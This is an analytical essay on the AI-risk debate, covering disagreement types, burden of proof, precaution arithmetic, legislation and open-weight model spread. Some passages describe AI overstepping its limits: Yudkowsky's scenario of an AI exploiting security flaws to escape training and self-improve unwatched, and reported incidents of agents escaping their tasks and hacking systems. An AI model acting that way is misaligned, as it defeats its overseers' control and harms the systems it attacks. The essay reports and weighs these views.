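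Arguments about AI companions are more often about values and definitions, which together make up 40% of the roots about AI and relationships, compared with 15% for existential risk. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, told Fridman that 80% of conversations with it make users feel better straight away. Andrew Huberman, a neuroscientist, worried in his own interview about AI personas on dating apps because he prefers real human contact. He could accept all of Kuyda's measurements and still think that comfort from a machine is worth less than comfort from a person. The models found three collisions between Kuyda and Huberman, all about values.

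Even here, causes are the largest group of roots. The sample is also much smaller, at 255 pairs, and the results for values and definitions are uncertain enough that both could be at their base rates. The contrast with existential risk is clearer in individual pairs, such as Kuyda and Huberman, than in the totals.

### How far to trust the numbers

The thousands of pairs provide less evidence than their number suggests, because each conclusion appears in many of them. Truong and colleagues allowed for this by redrawing the sets of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions at random 2,000 times and recalculating the results. Among the roots about existential risk, causes stayed between 6 and 17 percentage points above their base rate, forecasts between 11 and 19 points above, and facts between 16 and 24 points below. These ranges are probably still somewhat too narrow, because one guest can supply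 several conclusions and the calculation treats them as if they came from different people.

All the arguments come from one podcast, whose host likes to ask how things work. In the first version of the study, academics and industry executives made up over 60% of the guests who discussed AI risk, and 88% of the guests were men. These people are used to arguing from mechanisms. The study might have found a very different mix of premises in Joe Allen's speech to the hard-right crowd in Dallas, where he spoke of "algorithmic immigrants".

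Most of the paired guests never debated each other. LeCun and Yampolskiy are an exception, since Yampolskiy says they argue on Facebook. The pairing of chip designer Jim Keller (episode 70) with Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis (episode 475) is more typical. Years of AI progress separate their interviews, so any difference between them may partly reflect what each man had seen by then. Neither man could correct the other's reading of what he had said.

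The bigger worry is that the study used language models to identify which disagreements were about causes. In earlier experiments with short written scenarios, Koçak and colleagues found that models could diagnose the source of a conflict nearly as well as people, but attributed conflicts to differences over causes too often. This bias is in the same direction as one of the study's main results. The study's models are newer and may not have it, but nobody has tested them for it.

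The human check covered only the first stage. Two reviewers compared 200 chains with the 30 summaries the models had extracted them from. They found nothing invented and accepted 196 chains without reservation. In an earlier round, one of them noticed that the models sometimes altered premises, and the researchers then improved the method. The second round used the same 30 summaries, though, so it doesn't show how well the improved method works on new ones. The reviewers also didn't check the summaries against the interviews or judge any of the collisions.

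The evidence for the later stages is how often the models agreed. On existential risk, all three agreed 86% of the time on whether a pair conflicted. The two separate models found the same collision 74% of the time but traced it to exactly the same premises only 60% of the time. When they found the same collision, they gave it the same type in 85% of cases. These rates are fairly good, but models that share a bias would also agree.

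The choice of base rate affects the result for facts most. Truong and colleagues also compared the roots with all the collisions, instead of with all the premises. On that comparison, facts make up 19.0% of the roots and 18.7% of the collisions, and forecasts are also about as common as expected. Causes are only about three points more common among the roots. The large gaps in the table therefore show which kinds of premise people dispute at all, not that facts are unusually rare among the deepest disagreements.

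The labels are also imprecise, and some of the 19% of roots labelled as facts may really be forecasts. "Countermeasures always emerge" is labelled a fact because it describes the past, but LeCun's argument depends on it staying true. In the first version, the models labelled as a fact the claim that nobody can control superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet.

The result for values depends heavily on premises that the models supplied. In the first version, they added to Yampolskiy's argument the unstated premise that the destruction of humanity is bad, which LeCun obviously accepts. It's harder to recover a value the two sides don't share if neither mentions it, such as how much risk of extinction is worth taking to cure diseases sooner. Some values also come up elsewhere in the conversation. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun calls the concentration of power through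 proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else", which is partly a judgement about what matters most but isn't in his chain about catastrophic risk. The study is good evidence that advocates and skeptics rarely argue openly about values, but weaker evidence that they hold the same ones.

### What would settle each kind of disagreement

If the labels are roughly right, they suggest how to handle each kind of disagreement. People can check a forecast by waiting and test a claim about causes through research, but they have to negotiate differences over values. In Koçak's earlier experiments, participants expected disagreements over values to be harder to resolve, and more likely to turn personal, than disagreements over causes.

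Jobs are the easiest example. The economist Paul Krugman told Fridman that robots were not taking all the jobs, while the investor Kai-Fu Lee expected displacement to be modest for five years and then increase quickly. Statistics can show whether displacement is happening now, and researchers can check the rest of Lee's claim later.

Waiting for a superintelligence to fail is a poor way to find out whether people could recover, because if Yampolskiy is right, nobody would survive. The evidence has to come from smaller failures, which the two sides interpret differently. After people stop an attack by rogue AI agents, as in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, LeCun could say that countermeasures had worked again. Yampolskiy told Fridman that small accidents act like vaccines, because people see that everyone is still here and carry on. Truong and colleagues cite research on organisations by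 Cronin and Weingart, who argue that more information won't resolve this kind of conflict, since each side interprets it through its own understanding of the problem.

Showing people where they differ can also backfire. Guilbeault and colleagues found in 2024 that people became less open to an opponent's arguments after learning that the opponent thought differently. Truong and colleagues suspect this happened because people came to see the opponent as a member of another group. Explaining the sources of a disagreement may therefore help an audience more than it helps the debaters.

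To be checked, a forecast also needs a date or a sign that both sides accept in advance. LeCun's "gradually" has neither, and Yampolskiy's century is too long to help anyone decide what to do now. LeCun was still calling fears about AI overblown in a 2026 keynote, according to the blog post *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), and his argument includes no event that would have changed his mind by then. The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration tried to address this kind of problem by asking people on both sides to forecast nearer events.

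## Who has to prove what?

Whoever makes a claim has to support it. Max Tegmark therefore had to explain to the Toronto audience how a superhuman AI could get from a laboratory to killing everyone, and Yann LeCun had to explain how engineers could build an AI that stays within the limits people set. Even if both men had made their case perfectly, the audience still wouldn't have known whether companies should be free to train the next model in the meantime. That depends on a separate duty to show that an action is safe before taking it. People arguing about AI often treat the two duties as one.

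American law places the burden of proof differently for drugs and dietary supplements. A company that wants to sell a new drug must first give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that it's safe, even if nobody has claimed that it's poisonous. If the company sells a herbal extract as a dietary supplement, the FDA generally has to show that the product is unsafe before taking it off the market. Under that rule, ephedra, a stimulant that doctors had linked to heart attacks and strokes, stayed on sale as a supplement until 2004. Congress chose both rules, and it could have assigned the burden differently without any change in the facts about the products.

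### How argumentation theorists assign the burden

Richard Whately, an English logician who became Archbishop of Dublin, gave the classic account of presumption in *Elements of Rhetoric* (1828). He thought that it favours whatever already exists. Change isn't good in itself, so whoever proposes it has to give a reason. The existing arrangement stays until somebody gives a sufficient reason against it, which doesn't mean that it's probably right. Whately also saw that presumptions can conflict. Someone who wants to lift a legal restriction is proposing a change, but can answer that every restriction is an evil in itself, so its defenders must show that it's needed.

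Both sides of the AI debate can use Whately's rule. Skeptics can say that companies already train models without asking permission, so a law requiring permission would be the change, and a restriction as well. Advocates can say that people have always been the most capable thinkers on Earth, so a company that builds something more capable is proposing the change. The rule protects what exists, but it doesn't specify whether that means the current practice or the current state of the world.

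Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher whose books include *Burden of Proof, Presumption and Argumentation* (2014), distinguished two burdens of proof. The burden of persuasion stays with one side throughout, as it does with a prosecutor. The evidential burden passes back and forth, because once a speaker has given a reasonable argument, the other side must answer it or concede the point. In Toronto, Bengio and Tegmark carried the burden of persuasion because they argued for the motion. When LeCun answered their scenarios by saying that engineers would build safety in step by step, the evidential burden passed to Bengio and Tegmark, who then had to explain why that would fail.

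Shifting the burden of providing evidence to the other side is a normal part of arguing. It becomes unfair when a speaker demands a refutation without first making an argument. "You can't prove that AI won't kill us" is unfair in this way if no argument comes before it, and so is "You can't prove that it will". A formal debate has a motion that fixes who must persuade whom. Debates in newspapers and on social media have no such rule, so each side can sincerely believe that the other has to make its case first.

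In *The Burden of Proof and Its Role in Argumentation* (2007), the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford doubted that the courtroom idea suits ordinary argument. They pointed out that a court needs a threshold for the evidence because it has to make a decision, and that the right threshold depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Most people think it's worse to jail an innocent person than to free a guilty one, so prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while somebody suing over a debt only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. People discussing whether something is true don't need a threshold, because each argument can raise or lower their confidence a little. By this reasoning, nobody can say how much proof is enough until they know which decision depends on it.

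Hahn and Oaksford also used probabilities to explain when a lack of evidence is itself evidence. If fifty careful trials find no toxic effects, that's a good reason to think a drug is safe, but a lack of known toxic effects isn't a good reason if nobody has tested the drug. The same reasoning applies to a skeptical argument that a reader quoted on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog. The argument is that advocates worried about models trained with 10^23 calculations, then about models trained with ten times as many, and both turned out to be safe.

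How much this record proves depends on how likely a dangerous model is to cause visible trouble early on. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. If nine in ten dangerous models would cause visible trouble early on, a period without trouble should lower that estimate to about 2%. If only one in twenty would, because the rest behave well until they are strong enough to do otherwise, the estimate should fall only to 19%. The record does count against predictions that those models would be dangerous, but it is much weaker evidence about models far more capable than the ones people have tried.

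### Each side's default

Marc Andreessen gave the best-known version of the skeptics' default position in an essay that his investment firm, a16z, published in June 2023. He asked advocates what their testable hypothesis was, what would prove it false, and how anyone could tell when the world was entering the danger zone. He complained that their main answer was "You can't prove it won't happen!" He has more influence now that he advises the president on science and technology, according to *Beyond P(doom)*, a podcast from the Washington think tank CSIS.

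Andreessen made a similar case on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Truong and colleagues used language models to break down such interviews, and the models recorded his premise that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, a version of a line Carl Sagan made famous. They also added a premise that Andreessen hadn't stated but that his whole argument depends on, that the destruction of humanity by AI is an extraordinary claim. On this view, people have been inventing technologies for thousands of years and have often panicked about them, but none has wiped out humanity. Anyone who says the next one will should bring strong evidence, and until someone does, companies may go on building.

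Advocates argue that earlier inventions such as looms and railways were worse than their users at nearly every kind of thinking, so their safe history is little evidence about a machine that thinks better than people do. To advocates, building such a machine is the extraordinary step, and anyone who takes a step that could endanger everybody should first show that it's safe. Since no company can do that yet, they think companies should wait. An advocate can hold this view without believing that a catastrophe is likely.

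A reader on Astral Codex Ten called arguments over the burden of proof "null hypothesis football". One side assumes the risk is zero until somebody proves it exists, and the other assumes AI is dangerous until somebody proves it's safe. The Forecasting Research Institute found the same split between the forecasters and AI experts it brought together, who disagreed over which claim was extraordinary.

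These two defaults lead each side to accuse the other of shifting the burden of proof. Andreessen thinks advocates make a frightening claim and leave everyone else to refute it. Advocates think he defends a dangerous project and leaves bystanders to prove it would hurt them. Both complaints have merit, but his is about claims and theirs is about actions, so neither refutes the other.

Both sides also claim more than their defaults allow. Andreessen goes beyond waiting for evidence and states that AI "will not destroy the world", on the grounds that it isn't alive, has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He has to support that claim, and a system can do damage nobody intended without being alive, as the agents in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident did. An advocate makes the matching mistake by going from "nobody can show that this is safe" to "this will probably kill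 us", because not knowing whether a system is safe doesn't show that disaster is likely.

The advocates' default also depends on AI becoming more capable than people. A reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast site had good reason to ask why a writer had called AI "potentially more powerful than any human". Andreessen describes AI as a tool that augments human intelligence, and if that were all it ever did, the history of earlier tools would be a reasonable guide. Advocates still have to defend their premise, though AI's progress since 2023 has made that easier.

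Truong and colleagues compared Andreessen's argument with that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has been warning about superhuman AI since the early 2000s. Yudkowsky told Fridman that companies train AI systems on computers connected to the internet, and that a system able to read code and find security flaws could get out without persuading anyone to help it. It could then improve itself on less closely guarded machines, where nobody was watching, until it was smart enough to kill everyone. The models traced the conflict to whether such arguments have any testable content and whether the story contradicts itself. Andreessen thinks it does, because the machine in it is clever enough to destroy the world but stupid enough to follow a rule blindly.

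On testability, Yudkowsky is right about the early steps and Andreessen is right about the last one. Laboratories can test whether a model finds security flaws, and AI agents have already broken into computers that nobody asked them to touch. Nobody can safely test whether a system that had escaped and improved itself could kill everyone. Mitchell made the same charge of contradiction in Toronto, and Byrnes's reply to her works here too, because a machine can understand a rule without caring about it.

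The study can't show how often debates depend on this kind of question because its five types of premise don't separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about what counts as good evidence. The researchers acknowledge this limitation.

### When is a precaution worth its cost?

Hahn and Oaksford's point about decisions is easier to see with numbers. A precaution is worth taking if

probability of the disaster × share of the risk removed × loss > cost of the precaution.

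Suppose a skeptic puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and an advocate puts it at 20%, but they agree that a certain precaution would halve the risk. The skeptic then expects the precaution to save 0.05% of the loss, and the advocate expects it to save 10%. The table shows what each should decide if the precaution costs 0.1% of the loss and if it costs 0.01%.

| | Expected saving | If it costs 0.1% of the loss | If it costs 0.01% of the loss |
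|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic, 0.1% risk | 0.05% of the loss | Not worth it | Worth it |
| Advocate, 20% risk | 10% of the loss | Worth it | Worth it |

The advocate thinks the risk is 200 times as high as the skeptic does, but they disagree only about whether to take the more expensive precaution. The burden of proof for each decision is its break-even probability, which is 0.2% for the more expensive precaution and 0.02% for the cheaper one. If a precaution's cost falls to a tenth, the probability that advocates have to establish also falls to a tenth, without any new evidence about AI.

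If the loss is the lives of the eight billion people alive today, even 0.01% of it is 800,000 lives, and 0.1% is eight million. About 60 million people die every year. If AI would soon lead to medicines that prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it for a year would lead to six million more deaths. If the delay halved the risk, the skeptic would expect it to save four million lives and should refuse it, while the advocate would expect it to save 800 million and should accept. A one-month delay would lead to half a million more deaths, and both should accept it if it also halved the risk, but a month is unlikely to do that.

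Much of the disagreement over proof is therefore about how much harm the restrictions would do. Andreessen's essay describes the proposed restrictions as ranging from a ban on AI development to military airstrikes on data centers and nuclear war. He thought that stopping the spread of AI would take a world government monitoring every computer, after which "we would not have a society left to protect". If that's what precaution means, it would do about as much harm as the disaster it is meant to prevent, and hardly any probability of disaster would justify it. An advocate who wants a few months of independent testing has a far smaller burden in mind. The two could argue about who has to prove what without noticing that they are thinking of different laws.

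Cost doesn't explain every such quarrel. Another reader on Astral Codex Ten put the risk above zero only because zero isn't a real probability, and didn't think a more exact number was worth working out. If this reader's figure is 0.001%, even the cheaper precaution isn't worth taking. Few people have any feeling for the difference between 0.1% and 0.001%, but it decides the answer here, so a skeptic who says "0.1%" just to be polite concedes more than they mean to.

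The share of the risk that a precaution removes matters as much as the probability. If the advocate thought the more expensive precaution would remove less than 0.5% of the risk, perhaps because it applied to one country and AI projects elsewhere carried on, they should reject it, even at a 20% risk. This is one way someone like Steven Byrnes can see a very big danger and still oppose a particular ban. Andreessen thinks the greatest risk is China winning the race for AI. If slowing American companies made that more likely, a restriction could add to the total danger, and a higher estimate of the probability of a rogue AI would not be enough to justify it.

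The calculation also leaves out Dean Ball's option of waiting for evidence. Waiting avoids precautions against dangers that turn out not to exist, but if a danger is real, waiting is safe only if the warning comes in time.

Andreessen's maxim that extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof is a sound rule for belief, but much less proof may be enough to justify a cheap precaution. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe starts at one in 10,000, and somebody then finds evidence that is a hundred times more likely to turn up if the danger is real than if it isn't. The chance rises to about 1%. Andreessen could fairly say that the claim was still unproved and probably false. But a precaution that halved a 1% risk would save, on average, 0.5% of the loss, which is more than either precaution in the table costs.

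### Does not knowing make it safe?

Some skeptics argue from uncertainty. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in 2023 that nobody at the start of the printing press or the age of fossil fuels had any real idea of what would follow, and that nobody can foresee the effects of AI either. He described extinction as one distant possibility among many, adding that "All the possibilities are distant, I cannot stress that enough", and concluded that society should go ahead with AI.

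Alexander called this the safe uncertainty fallacy in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, his Astral Codex Ten reply to Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution (MR). The fallacy is to conclude that things will be fine because nobody has any idea how they will go. He looked for a stronger argument behind Cowen's words and came up with three candidates.

Some skeptics argue that the base rate (how often something has happened in comparable cases) of things killing humanity is very low, so estimates of the risk from AI should stay low without strong evidence to raise them. Scott Alexander asked what the base rate is for a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth. Neither that nor building an AI smarter than people has ever happened, so neither has a base rate of its own. A skeptic can compare AI with a hundred major inventions that didn't kill everyone, while Alexander can compare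 it with the dozen or so times a smarter species replaced an earlier human ancestor, which would put the base rate near 100%. People on the forum LessWrong call this exchange "reference class tennis".

Alexander offered the ancestors to show that the game is pointless, and they make a poor base rate, since fossils suggest that *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* lived in East Africa at the same time for several hundred thousand years. A reader on Astral Codex Ten objected more generally that chimpanzees are much smarter than mice but couldn't easily wipe out the mice around them. The reader argued that humans dominate other animals because their intelligence is of a different kind, and that nobody has shown that AI will make another such leap. This weakens the advocates' favourite comparison, though it doesn't restore the one with inventions.

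Another argument is that extinction is one of a hundred possible outcomes, so it has a 1% chance. Alexander replied that aliens approaching in a ship might want to study us, trade with us, convert us or kill us, and that listing more friendly possibilities doesn't make the ship any safer. The 1% figure follows only if all hundred outcomes are equally likely, and nothing makes them so.

The last candidate is the rule that anything unproved counts as false. Alexander compared it to experts saying, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, that there was no evidence the virus spread between people. The virus did spread between people, and the evidence was missing only because nobody had yet done the studies.

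Alexander's replies to all three are sound, but he went too far at the end, where he wrote that anyone with total uncertainty about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. If we apply that rule to "AI will kill everyone in the 2030s" and to the same statement about the 2040s and the 2050s, the probabilities add up to 150%, although at most one of the statements can be true. The rule has the same fault he found in the list of alien scenarios, because the answer depends on how somebody happens to divide up the possibilities. He didn't use the rule for his own estimate of 33%, which he said came from thinking about the question for a long time.

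He also passed over Cowen's best point, that it's easier to imagine how something breaks than how everything holds together, so the longer someone thinks about the future from scratch, the more pessimistic they become. Cowen also mocked, with some justification, a "nine-part argument based upon eight new conceptual categories". If an argument needs nine steps and each has a 70% chance of being right, the whole argument has a 4% chance. That is a good reason to distrust a confident prediction of doom, but it doesn't justify going ahead without precautions, because 4% is far above the break-even probability for either precaution in the table, and there may be other routes to the same disaster.

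### Can a tiny probability justify anything?

The charge against advocates is called Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky coined the term, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote a short dialogue about it in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back the next day with an enormous reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however small a chance Pascal gives the promise, the mugger can name a reward big enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet, so something is wrong with this way of deciding.

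Advocates run into the problem when they count future generations as part of the loss. Bostrom has estimated that the Earth could support at least 10^16 more human lives if it stays habitable for another billion years. By that estimate, a precaution that halved a one-in-a-billion risk of losing them would save five million lives on average, so it would be worth taking even if it caused almost five million actual deaths. Few people would accept that. A reader on Astral Codex Ten made fun of this kind of reasoning by suggesting that a fleet of Vogons, the aliens who demolish the Earth in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, might already be on its way, and that rapid progress in AI might be our only hope. Nobody can prove that there is no fleet, so if bare possibilities count as reasons for caution, they also count as reasons to race ahead.

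Advocates reply that the probabilities aren't tiny. The researchers who answered the 2023 survey gave a median probability of 5% to an outcome as bad as extinction, and people insure their houses against fires they consider much less likely. A skeptic who distrusts the survey has to argue that the figure is wrong, not that advocates are letting a negligible chance decide everything.

A useful test is to leave out future generations and see whether the conclusion still holds. In the table, the cheaper precaution was worth taking at a risk of 0.1%, counting only people alive today, so the argument for it is not a Pascal's mugging. Skeptics are right to be suspicious of an argument that fails without trillions of unborn people, especially if its probability is a guess.

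Advocates can point to AI agents that have already broken out of their tasks, whereas there is no evidence of a Vogon fleet. The reader anticipated this reply and said that predictions about superintelligent AI have no good science behind them either. That claim is too strong after the incidents of 2026, though none of them came close to causing extinction.

### The same dispute in Congress

Legislators have to choose a default, because a law must specify what happens when neither side can prove its case. In late 2026, two proposals in the US Congress had opposite defaults.

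Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the bill would create a full licensing system, under which a company would need approval before releasing an advanced AI model. Independent organisations would check the models, and if their evidence were inconclusive, the company could not release the model. The same rule applies to new drugs. A few months earlier, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had pointed to researchers losing control of AI agents and to Congress's failure to regulate social media, so he was thinking about the danger of acting too late.

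Anthropic had been circulating its own bill, which Politico published in October and The Next Web described that month in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If the evidence was inconclusive, the model would go on sale, as a dietary supplement would. The word "imminent" raises the standard further, because a regulator with good evidence of a danger several years away would still lose.

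Amodei is one of the most prominent safety advocates, yet his company's draft gave developers the benefit of the doubt. One reasonable argument for this is that a government that can withhold licences can withhold one from a company it dislikes, and a judge who demands evidence makes that harder. Safety advocates nevertheless called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. On the calculation above, the standard makes sense if blocking a safe model is very harmful or if there is plenty of warning before a model becomes dangerous, but Amodei usually disagrees with skeptics on both points.

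Other proposals fall in between. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported on a draft that combined a power to block models with a duty of care. Under an ordinary duty of care, a company can act without permission but can be held responsible afterwards for carelessness. Andreessen relied on the law similarly when he argued in his essay that hacking, theft and terrorism are already crimes. This approach works for harms that courts survive, but nobody could sue or prosecute after an extinction, so the law can address that risk only beforehand.

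Whately's presumption for existing arrangements has also started to favour safety advocates instead of skeptics. Hashim and colleagues wrote that MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If companies already need the government's agreement in practice, skeptics can no longer say that free release is the existing arrangement and that requiring approval would be a change. They can still use Whately's other presumption, that every restriction needs a justification.

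Legislators could also divide the burden, as Walton's distinction suggests. A developer has the model, the training records and the people who built it, so it makes sense for the developer to produce the evidence even if the government has to persuade the court. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and the White House's SI Force has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. That kind of access would give regulators a better chance of meeting even a demanding standard of proof.

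A licence to release a model would come too late to prevent Yudkowsky's scenario, in which the AI escapes while its makers are still training it. The SAFE draft would have evaluators test models before companies use them internally, as well as before release. It would also let the government limit how fast a model's capabilities grow during development, though most of its rules would take 18 months to come into force.

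## What do the arguments assume about how widely AI will spread?

A licensing law binds only the developers who need a licence, so its value depends on how soon others can offer the same abilities without one. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found in 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones, whose weights are kept private, by four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten months for open models from January to September 2025. AISI's leading example was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released in June. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got a similar result. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model's hacking skills level with those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and its overall ability level with that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous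 December.

An advocate and a skeptic can both accept these figures. LeCun uses fast spread to argue that a catastrophe is unlikely, and advocates use it to argue the opposite. Their conclusions differ because of other premises, which speakers often leave out.

### The same fact in two arguments

Here is LeCun's argument, using the premises that Truong and colleagues drew from his interview with Fridman and adding two that it needs:

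1. AI breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry, so nobody gains a lasting advantage.
2. Good AI systems can stop bad ones, and countermeasures have followed every past breakthrough.
3. (Unstated) Defenders will have those good systems in place before attackers strike.
4. (Unstated) People can recover from any attack that gets through.
5. So the catastrophic risks are manageable.

The advocates' argument starts from the same place:

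1. AI breakthroughs spread quickly, so many companies, governments and individuals will have powerful AI.
2. Some of them will be careless or malicious.
3. (Often unstated) Defenders can't stop every one of them.
4. (Often unstated) A single failure could do damage that nobody can undo.
5. So the least careful actor sets the risk for everybody.

LeCun's example shows how much his argument depends on being able to recover from failures. He expects each of us to have an AI assistant at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate us, and to rely on it as we rely on a spam filter. A spam filter that catches 999 of every 1,000 spam messages works well because the one it misses does little harm. If people made a few thousand attempts to release engineered viruses, a defence with the same record would let a few through, which would be a disaster.

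The two arguments fit into one formula. Suppose *n* actors have a dangerous AI system, each has a probability *p* of setting off a disaster in a given year, and defenders stop a share *d* of those disasters. If the actors are independent, then

chance of a disaster that year = 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))^*n*.

If *p* is 0.1% and there is no defence, the chance of a disaster is 0.5% with five actors and 39% with 500. If defenders stop 99 disasters in 100, the chance with 500 actors falls back to 0.5%. Advocates assume that the number of actors, *n*, will grow while the share of disasters stopped, *d*, stays the same, whereas LeCun assumes that both will grow. If one of the original five actors has a *p* of 10%, the total chance is about 10% however careful the other four are, which is what advocates mean when they talk about the least careful actor.

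The formula leaves out LeCun's main worry, which is what the few actors would do if *n* stayed small. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that keeping AI "under lock and key" would let a handful of companies control everything people read and hear. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a related objection to *Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement from employees of AI companies. According to Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic back calls for US to pace tech development*, he wrote that superintelligence shouldn't be "restricted to a few institutions". Advocates who want fewer actors have to say who those actors would be and what would restrain them.

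### Four assumptions and the evidence for them

Two works from 2025 state their assumptions more openly than most debaters. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, favours resilience, which means preparing society to absorb and limit harm. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, favours nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

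The two camps disagree least about how fast AI spreads. Anyone can download the weights of a published model, and nobody can recall them. Know-how spreads through research papers, staff who change jobs, and copying. In a November report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) said that Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and reproduce their abilities.

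Use also spreads quickly. Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) reports that the committees looked at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. All three use Chinese open-weight models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) adds that Chinese models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with Airbnb's guests and hosts, and that DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer anything, so sales figures don't include any of this use.

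The committees concluded that people can no longer assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Their best example is Z.ai's newest open model, which in September could build complete hacking tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That comparison comes from an American competitor of Z.ai, but it's consistent with the two government institutes' measurements. All of these estimates may somewhat understate the gap, because testers date a closed model from its release, and the company may have had it for months by then.

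People disagree much more about whether defenders gain as much as attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor think defenders usually gain more, because a company can search its own systems for flaws and fix them before anyone else finds them. They point out that Google has added language models to the tools it uses to test open-source software. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI often favours the attacker. Recent events support both views. At the DealBook Summit in November, Clem Delangue of Hugging Face described how his company had used AI to fight off the agents that attacked it. In South Korea, however, an attacker broke into several of the largest banks within days, using an AI tool that ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

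Many cyber defences already exist, but they help only if organisations install them in time. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI warned that defenders have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack when cheap open models are so close behind the best closed ones. In a 2026 follow-up to their essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor recall that people dealt with computer worms through better patching, automated testing and rewards for reporting flaws, without restricting access to computers.

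Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument is that organisations take years to absorb new technology. They note in the follow-up that attackers don't have to go through that slow process, which is awkward for their argument because defenders do. If hospitals are slow to adopt AI for treating patients, they will probably be slow to adopt it for protecting patients' records, and attackers have the advantage in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk.

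The evidence on recovery covers only hacking. A bank can reset passwords and repay its customers, which supports LeCun's premise for hacking but is little evidence about biological viruses, because nobody can patch the human body that quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about AI virologists as well as AI hackers, and they hold that one failure may be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a terrorist still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can stop bioweapons by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous substances. That is reasonable, but the screening has to work before AI is good enough to help people get round it.

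The last assumption concerns chips and data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues compare advanced AI chips to fissile material, which governments track and lock up because nobody can make a nuclear bomb without it. Narayanan and Kapoor say AI has no such physical bottleneck. They call the US export controls on chips a modest measure that does little to keep dangerous abilities from spreading. Despite the controls, Chinese models are at most a few months behind at hacking, perhaps partly because copying from American models takes less computing power than developing everything from scratch. Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training it. Restricting chips therefore gives governments some control over who trains the largest models but very little over who uses a model once its weights are public.

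The table shows which policy follows from four combinations of answers.

| How fast does AI spread? | Who gains more? | Can people recover from one failure? | Do chips allow control? | Policy that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within months | Defenders | Yes | No | Publish models and strengthen defences |
| Within months | Attackers | No | Yes | Restrict chips and weights, and build defences meanwhile |
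| Over years | Either | No | Yes | Pause the largest training runs |
| Within months | Attackers | No | No | No good option; build defences and delay what can be delayed |

For hacking, the evidence from late 2026 suggests that AI capabilities spread fast, attackers gain a temporary advantage, people can recover from the damage, and chips offer little control. This combination isn't in the table, and it favours heavy spending on defence and short delays before a release. The answers could be quite different for engineered viruses, so someone might sensibly support open models in general but want a model's knowledge of virology withheld.

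### Resilience and nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" to mean any policy that limits who can get powerful AI, including export controls on chips, licences and bans on open weights. They think such policies fail because the methods are already public and training keeps getting cheaper, so governments would need ever harsher measures to get the same result. They also think these policies create weak points. If everyone depends on a few models, a flaw in one exposes everyone, just as computer worms could spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Windows.

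Their best example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving up their passwords. An AI model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a criminal. Refusing all such requests would block honest users, while granting them would help criminals. Email filters and secure browsers avoid this problem because they act when the attack arrives.

Most of what they propose, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, would help whether or not AI ever becomes superintelligent. The exception is their support for open releases, which they admit might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise governments to go ahead cautiously and be ready to change course, but a government that changes its mind can't remove the models already on people's computers. It can only stop later releases.

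The follow-up essay compares restrictions on AI with US efforts to restrict encryption software, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations dropped most of those limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the essay's conclusion, because encryption mostly protects people and the dispute is about whether hacking models do too.

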